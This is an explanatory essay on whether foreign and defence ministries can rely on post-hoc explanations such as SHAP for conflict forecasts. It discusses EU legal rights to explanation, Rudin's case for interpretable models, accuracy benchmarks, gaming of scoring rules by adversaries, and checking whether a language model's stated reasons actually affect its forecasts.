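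On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. She has a separate right to check that the data are correct.

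A company can't withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or the supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore rejects an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment does not mention SHAP, and the Court's suggestion fits a counterfactual or a what-if query better, since SHAP values don't show what would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to what-if access and to information about disagreement among models. The judgment gives some support to providing what-if information but doesn't require companies to let people query their models.

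Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when an official makes the final decision. It covers systems that assess creditworthiness, assess the risks posed by travellers, or help officials examine visa, residence and asylum applications. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it does not include a right to test the model.

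Most of the rules for these systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the new *Article 113* delays the main requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

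The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation runs them. It would normally cover a consulate's tool for assessing visa applicants but not a tool used only for national security, even if both flagged the same traveller. The traveller may have no way of knowing which tool led to a visa refusal. Article 86 protects only people who are subject to a decision, so it gives nobody a right to an explanation when a ministry changes its policy after reading a conflict forecast.

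## Deciding whether to rely on post-hoc explanations in security and diplomacy

EU law leaves foreign and defence ministries largely free to decide whether to act on a forecast that comes with a SHAP chart. Researchers disagree about what ministries should do. The strictest view is that they shouldn't use any model that needs a separate explanation.

### Use a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). By her definition, a black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or is kept secret by its owner. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation can't match such a model in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%,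 and an official can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. That model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simple model could imitate the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

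Two of her practical objections apply well to security. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and many may not know that. Similarly, an analyst who hears that ceasefire talks have collapsed needs to know whether the forecast already includes that news. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

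Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for SHAP, because exact SHAP values can be correct for one prediction without reproducing the rest of the model. She notes that a large logical model can have a small explanation for each case, and suggests calling the output of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions", which suits SHAP. But an accurate summary can still give an official a false belief, as it did with the border crossing that determined a forecast but had a SHAP value of zero.

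In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) say policymakers rarely distinguish readable models from black boxes with explanations added afterwards. They advise governments to allow post-hoc explanations in law enforcement, finance and health care only as a last resort, if at all.

All three hold senior posts at PolyML, a company that develops explainable models, and the paper promotes a technique for choosing a model's features before building it. They say this makes a model fully interpretable whatever algorithm it uses, but it doesn't, because knowing which features a model uses doesn't tell you how it combines them. The invented district's model has only three features, but an ensemble of hundreds of trees could still combine them in ways nobody can follow.

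### Three kinds of readable model

A *scoring rule* adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm learned from data to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. People get a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24, and lose a point for being 40 or older. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local offence, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk. A score of 1 means 50%, and 0 means 26.9%. Anyone can check the sum or see how one fewer point would change the risk.

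An *additive model* replaces the points with one curve per feature. As *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains, the curves can take any shape, so the effect of deaths might rise steeply up to 20 deaths and then level off. Suppose such a model starts the district at log-odds of −3.0, then adds 2.0 for its deaths, 0.9 for its drought and 0.5 for low trust. The total is 0.4, or a 60% risk. With normal rainfall, the total would be −0.5, or 38%. The official can read both answers from the model's graphs, without background data or a value function.

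*Rough sets* group cases with identical descriptions and check whether every case in a group had the same outcome. Tshilidzi Marwala recommends them for diplomacy in the United Nations University article *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026). This table shows the method on 77 invented districts.

| Recent deaths | Drought | Past districts | Violence followed | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12 | 12 | Certain violence |
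| Yes | No | 10 | 4 | Uncertain |
| No | Yes | 15 | 2 | Uncertain |
| No | No | 40 | 0 | Certain peace |

The first row gives the rule "if there have been recent deaths and a drought, expect violence". The middle rows form the boundary region, which Marwala considers the most important output because it shows diplomats where the evidence is unclear. He would add fuzzy logic, which lets a district belong partly to a category, for example to "high tension" with a degree of 0.6.

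"Certain" is too strong a word. Even if violence followed in only 78% of districts with deaths and drought, all 12 districts in a sample of 12 would have violence about 5% of the time. A single misrecorded district would move a whole group into the boundary region, and conflict records contain many errors. Marwala reports no test of how well such rules forecast.

He also ends by recommending hybrids that use complex models to find risks and readable ones to explain them. But a rough-set rule used to explain a neural network's forecast is itself a post-hoc explanation, so someone would have to check how closely it follows the network, as the VIEWS team does with its surrogates.

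### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing them significantly improved the forecasts.

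Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of black box, an additive model and a linear model on 13 real datasets. They also built a predictor by averaging each feature's SHAP values over ranges of that feature and adding up the averages. The table compares these models by AUC, the score used in the malware tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

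| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the results lean against Rudin but don't settle the matter. A user can keep the black box's extra accuracy, and the SHAP values convey nearly as much about the task as the additive model does. But the same figures also support using the additive model if someone is satisfied with what the SHAP curves show, since it is slightly more accurate than the predictor built from those curves and needs no separate explanation. The black box's remaining advantage comes from interactions, which the curves leave out.

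Other comparisons disagree about the size of the gap. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) question whether the gap exists, and in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) regard that study as strong evidence against it. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, ranked above XGBoost on a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes.

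The benchmark *TabArena* (2025), by contrast, rates the explainable boosting machine below CatBoost, a tree ensemble. It scores methods on head-to-head results, as in chess, and the best version of the explainable boosting machine scored 1292 to CatBoost's 1489. Under the usual chess formula, that gap means CatBoost would win on about three datasets in four, though it doesn't show by how much. The gap has probably widened since. In the November 2026 ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), large models pretrained on tables of data took the top places, and the leader won about 95% of its comparisons.

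None of these benchmarks tests conflict forecasts, but DynENet, a readable method, has been tested on forecasting conflict deaths. It fits a separate linear model for each country, choosing from about 700 variables. It ranked seventh among competing forecasts by squared error, but was well above the median on 12 of 13 measures. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, so an office that wants to forecast outbreaks of conflict should try several.

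Rudin suggests that governments could ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well or, less strictly, make developers report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The reporting rule seems right for a ministry because it takes some analysts' time but lets the ministry compare the models on its own data. A small gain from a black box could easily be noise from retraining, as the West African study showed.

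Models of a type usually considered interpretable can also be hard to interpret. Additive models often include joint effects for pairs of features, which software displays as contour plots. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds the plots from popular methods so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each joint effect to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted joint effects.

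Even a readable model predicts outcomes without showing what causes them. A scoring rule trained on the earlier peacekeeping example could add a point for districts with peacekeepers, and a minister who withdrew them to lower the score would make the same mistake as one who misread the SHAP chart. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another readable method, warns that its rules may reflect bias or measurement errors, and that users should not treat them as causal thresholds without checking them against subject knowledge. This warning matters more when a rule is clear, because "more than 20 deaths" sounds like a finding about violence even if the algorithm chose 20 because of a quirk in the data.

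### Accept an approximation if it helps

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. They point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. Similarly, they argue, an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how a model's output will change when its inputs do.

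In one experiment, radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw highlighted areas of the X-ray as well as the prediction. They followed correct predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often, which most of the experiments in the earlier section on presenting explanations did not find. The result shows that an explanation can help experts who can check it against something visible, as radiologists can with a highlighted patch of lung. An official can't check a SHAP bar for low trust in this way.

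Hatherley and colleagues also think post-hoc explanations can help doctors justify decisions when combined with evidence about the system's reliability, its training data and how its makers designed it. A footnote in their paper illustrates the danger with a manager who turns down an upgrade, citing the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason, but more money would not change the manager's mind, so the stated reason doesn't show what would. Diplomats need reasons they can act on, because a government facing sanctions will ask what it has to change. If the answer comes from a SHAP chart, the government may make that change and find that the forecast stays the same.

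In nuclear nonproliferation, researchers see explanations as a way to compensate for missing data. *Explainable AI* (2021), an article from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrasts online shopping, where data is plentiful and a bad recommendation does little harm, with judging whether a country is preparing to build a nuclear weapon. Few countries have ever done so, so a model has few examples to learn from. Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, says the system must therefore "at least produce explanations" that experts can check and correct.

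Experts can check a SHAP explanation well when they have independent knowledge precise enough to contradict the model. Staff at a nuclear laboratory know how plants process plutonium and which isotope ratios result, so they could recognise an attribution that physics rules out. Experts on civil war have less to go on, because almost any combination of drought, distrust and past violence sounds plausible. Scarce data also makes the explanation harder to test.

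Some conflict researchers would give up a little accuracy for a clearer model because they value forecasts partly as an aid to analysis. They argue that officials are unlikely to act on a warning they can't understand, and that comparing many forecasts can improve understanding of conflict in general. But so far the main lesson has been the familiar one that violence tends to recur. Models are weakest in places without recent fighting, such as Ethiopia's Tigray region before the 2020 war, so explanations are least likely to be informative there.

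### People can't fully explain themselves either

Requiring a machine to explain itself may hold it to a higher standard than a commander or a minister. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), an article for the security website War on the Rocks, describes experiments in which people gave confident but false reasons for their choices. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they said they chose it because of its box or because their mother bought it. In another, people picked one of two photographs, and researchers secretly showed them the other one when asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made.

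Kovite, a military lawyer, thinks the same weakness contributes to deaths in war. In 2015, US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The answer, that they must be hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, repeated the original assumption instead of checking it. Kovite suggests that an AI able to explain its decisions might be easier to correct than a person.

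That depends on the AI's explanations being better than the human ones, which Kovite presents as a hope for research then under way. Anyone with the model can recompute SHAP values, which is one advantage over introspection. But people still have to interpret the values, and in the experiment with scrambled charts, data scientists accepted false explanations of a model about as readily as Kovite's subjects accepted false explanations of themselves.

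Kovite's most famous case also illustrates the role of good reasons. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He said afterwards that a real attack would have involved more missiles, that the system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and that ground radar had detected nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite suspects was decisive.

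In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. His reasons were evidence that no missiles were coming, and another officer could have checked them. A SHAP chart of the warning system might have shown which sensor readings produced the alarm, but not whether those readings came from missiles. An official deciding whether to believe a warning needs the kind of reasons Petrov gave, which mostly come from outside the model.

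### Judge the model by its record

If explanations aren't evidence that a forecast is right, perhaps a ministry should ask only how well the model has performed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar argument for medicine in 2021, calling for thorough testing of models rather than reliance on explanations of single predictions. Hatherley and colleagues summarise one point in that argument as the difference between explaining an output and showing that a user should accept it. In September 2026, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez made the same distinction in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, noting that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

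Hospitals see enough cases to follow this advice, but new conflicts are rare. Suppose a ministry makes quarterly forecasts for 200 districts. That gives 800 results a year, but if new conflicts begin in 1% of cases, only eight are outbreaks. A model that warned of six of the eight would have a hit rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 97%. The true uncertainty is wider, because several of the outbreaks may belong to one war.

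Successful prevention makes good warnings look like false alarms, and it can also corrupt the next version of the model. Suppose the model gives 40 districts a 60% risk, so about 24 should see violence if no one intervenes. The ministry sends mediators to all 40, which halves the risk, and violence follows in 12. The model now seems to have greatly overestimated the risk. If its developers retrain it on these results without recording the mediation, it will learn to forecast 30% for such districts. The ministry might then decide that these districts no longer need mediators, and about 24 would see violence.

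Forecasts are easier to test if every intervention is recorded, or if a new model runs for a year without its forecasts being shown to people who could act on them. The second method gives a clearer test but is hard to defend if a hidden warning turns out to be right. Performance is therefore a good standard for forecasts of frequent events, such as next month's deaths in a continuing war, but a weak one for the first outbreak in a peaceful country. Explanations don't solve this problem, though they can prompt someone to look for more evidence. A warning that nobody can test needs support from outside the model before a ministry acts on it.

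### Involve the people closest to the conflict

In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, Hirblinger (2026) doubts that better forecasts alone will lead to earlier action. He distrusts random forests for high-stakes decisions because nobody can fully reconstruct how they reach an output. In fact, software can reconstruct this, but no person could follow the result. He is more concerned that outsiders design and run most warning systems, while the people who would have to respond can't question the results.

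Hirblinger's example is a tool from the Water, Peace and Security partnership, which used more than 80 variables to forecast conflict up to a year ahead. Its developers reported 86% accuracy for conflicts with at least ten casualties. Hirblinger warns that developers tend to tune such systems to predict too much conflict, which can waste the capacity for prevention. This can be a serious problem. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 districts where 30 will have violence, a model that correctly classifies 86% of the violent districts and 86% of the peaceful ones would raise 26 correct alarms and 136 false ones.

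Local people may know which alarms to ignore and about causes that satellites miss, such as a government's decision to build a dam. For Lake Turkana in Kenya, the partnership built a dashboard that combines rainfall, soil moisture and past violence with locally collected reports on water points. Hirblinger recommends giving communities access to the data and models, involving them in the design, and using simpler technology where resources are short.

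There is a strong case for consulting local people, who can identify a false record or a missing cause that no attribution method would find. But they may support one side, or be in danger if an armed group learns what they reported. Hirblinger doesn't present a trial in which local participation improved forecasts or responses, so a ministry should compare several local reports, as it would with other sources.

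### What security changes

Security and diplomacy involve more secrecy than medicine or banking, and opponents are more likely to study the models. A ministry may be unable to show outsiders the model, its data or the cases where it failed, so the checks that expose bad explanations in published research may never happen. The explanation itself may also need to be kept secret, since a bar labelled "intercepted calls: +15 points" reveals that someone is intercepting calls. Marwala proposes independent international auditors, and transparency standards that wouldn't require states to disclose sensitive capabilities.

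Deception weakens the case for making a model public. Rudin argues that gaming is less of a worry when a transparent model is well designed, because people then raise their credit scores by becoming better borrowers. But an army preparing an attack wants to lower its score without changing its plans. If it learns that a scoring rule adds two points for troops near the border, it can keep them in barracks until the last night. A ministry can still choose a readable model and keep it secret, so that its own analysts can see how it works. SHAP charts may also help them by showing when a forecast depends on a single source that an opponent could have planted.

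Forecasts can bring about what they predict. If a government publishes a 60% risk of fighting in a border district, traders may leave and militias may arm themselves, and the risk may rise to 80%. An explanation can make this worse by naming a group. A rival militia could cite "Low trust among herders adds 12 points" as proof that the herders are planning something, even though the statement only describes how the model produced its forecast.

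Other states will read an explanation for what it reveals about intentions. Suppose a ministry tells a neighbour that its forecast rose mainly because of activity at three camps. The neighbour learns which camps are under observation, may take the statement as a threat, and may assume that closing the camps would resolve the ministry's concerns. Software that generates captions from SHAP values doesn't choose words with the care that diplomats take over such statements.

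### What US and British rules ask for

Public rules in the US and Britain set general duties and leave the choice of method open. Witzel and colleagues (2024) described US explainability requirements as non-binding guidance, citing the four NIST principles and a 2022 White House blueprint that called for notice and explanation in proportion to risk but had no means of enforcement. In Britain, they pointed to guidance from the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute that describes six types of explanation, and to a transparency standard for public bodies whose algorithmic tools affect members of the public. They complained that the standard doesn't specify what counts as an adequate technical explanation.

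Intelligence and defence have their own rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted principles in 2022 that require the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. A SHAP chart with its settings could help meet either set of requirements, but it can't meet the directive's requirement to explain uncertainty, because it doesn't show how often the forecasts are right. Officials should check for later amendments to these documents and for classified rules.

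In June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that current policies and standards of practice can't settle how to validate machine-generated judgements or audit AI's influence on an assessment. The views are her own, not the agency's. Germany's information security office, the BSI, questions whether post-hoc explanations are secure and reliable enough for officially assessing AI products.

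### Forecasts from language models

Officials have been asking for explanations, and a language model can produce a page of reasons along with its forecast. Pfaff warns that such text sounds authoritative and can contain convincing but wrong hypotheses, and recommends that analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. There is also no guarantee that the reasons describe the calculation behind the forecast, because the model generates them as text. SHAP values at least come from running the model on altered inputs. An analyst can run a similar test on a language model by removing or reversing a stated reason in its input and asking for the forecast several more times. If the model attributes a 60% risk to a failed harvest and still gives about 60% when the report describes a good one, the harvest probably wasn't the reason. If the forecast does change,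 that shows only that the harvest matters to the model, and the other stated reasons may still have had no effect.

### Three uses

The positions conflict less for some uses than for others. The table applies each position to a SHAP explanation of a complex model. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since few of the sources discuss these exact uses.

| Position | Debugging a model | Directing an analyst's attention | Justifying a sanction or deployment |
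|---|---|---|---|
| Use readable models | Yes, while looking for a readable replacement | Only if no readable model is as accurate | No |
| Accept useful approximations | Yes | Yes | As one part of a larger case |
| People are opaque too | Yes | Yes | Yes, if held to the standard for human reasons |
| Judge by the record | Yes, but test the repair | Yes, if past alerts were useful | Only with a strong record, which makes the chart unnecessary |
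| Involve local people | Yes, with their help | Yes, if they can question the result | Only after they have helped interpret the forecast |

Debugging is the easiest case because a developer can check every fault an explanation suggests. Even Rudin accepts that explanations have some value here. She describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. She says that either a readable model or an explained one would have exposed the problem. She is too confident about that, given how often people missed the planted signals in the earlier experiments. A ministry can use SHAP to find faults, as the hospital did with its plots of model errors, but a sensible-looking chart isn't enough to show that a model is fit for use.

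An analyst with 200 districts and time to study 20 can use a SHAP chart to help decide where to begin. If a forecast has jumped and most of the increase comes from one count of displaced people, the analyst can call an aid agency to check the count. If the attribution is wrong, the analyst has wasted a phone call. The greater risk is that the model ranks a troubled district low and nobody examines it. The office could limit this risk by choosing four of the 20 districts at random from the low-risk group, which would also show how much the model is missing. A readable model of similar accuracy would work better, since the analyst could see directly which entry had raised the score.

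A sanction or a deployment needs evidence of what is happening, a reason to think the action will help, and the legal authority to take it. SHAP values provide none of these. The most permissive positions allow a SHAP chart into the file, but with conditions. Hatherley and colleagues want evidence of reliability to accompany it, and treating the chart like a human reason means letting others cross-examine it. The affected government or community will rarely be able to do that if the model is secret. The forecast may be a proper reason for the ministry to start investigating, and the file can record that it was. Before a minister signs, someone should remove the chart and the forecast from the draft and ask whether the remaining evidence supports the action.
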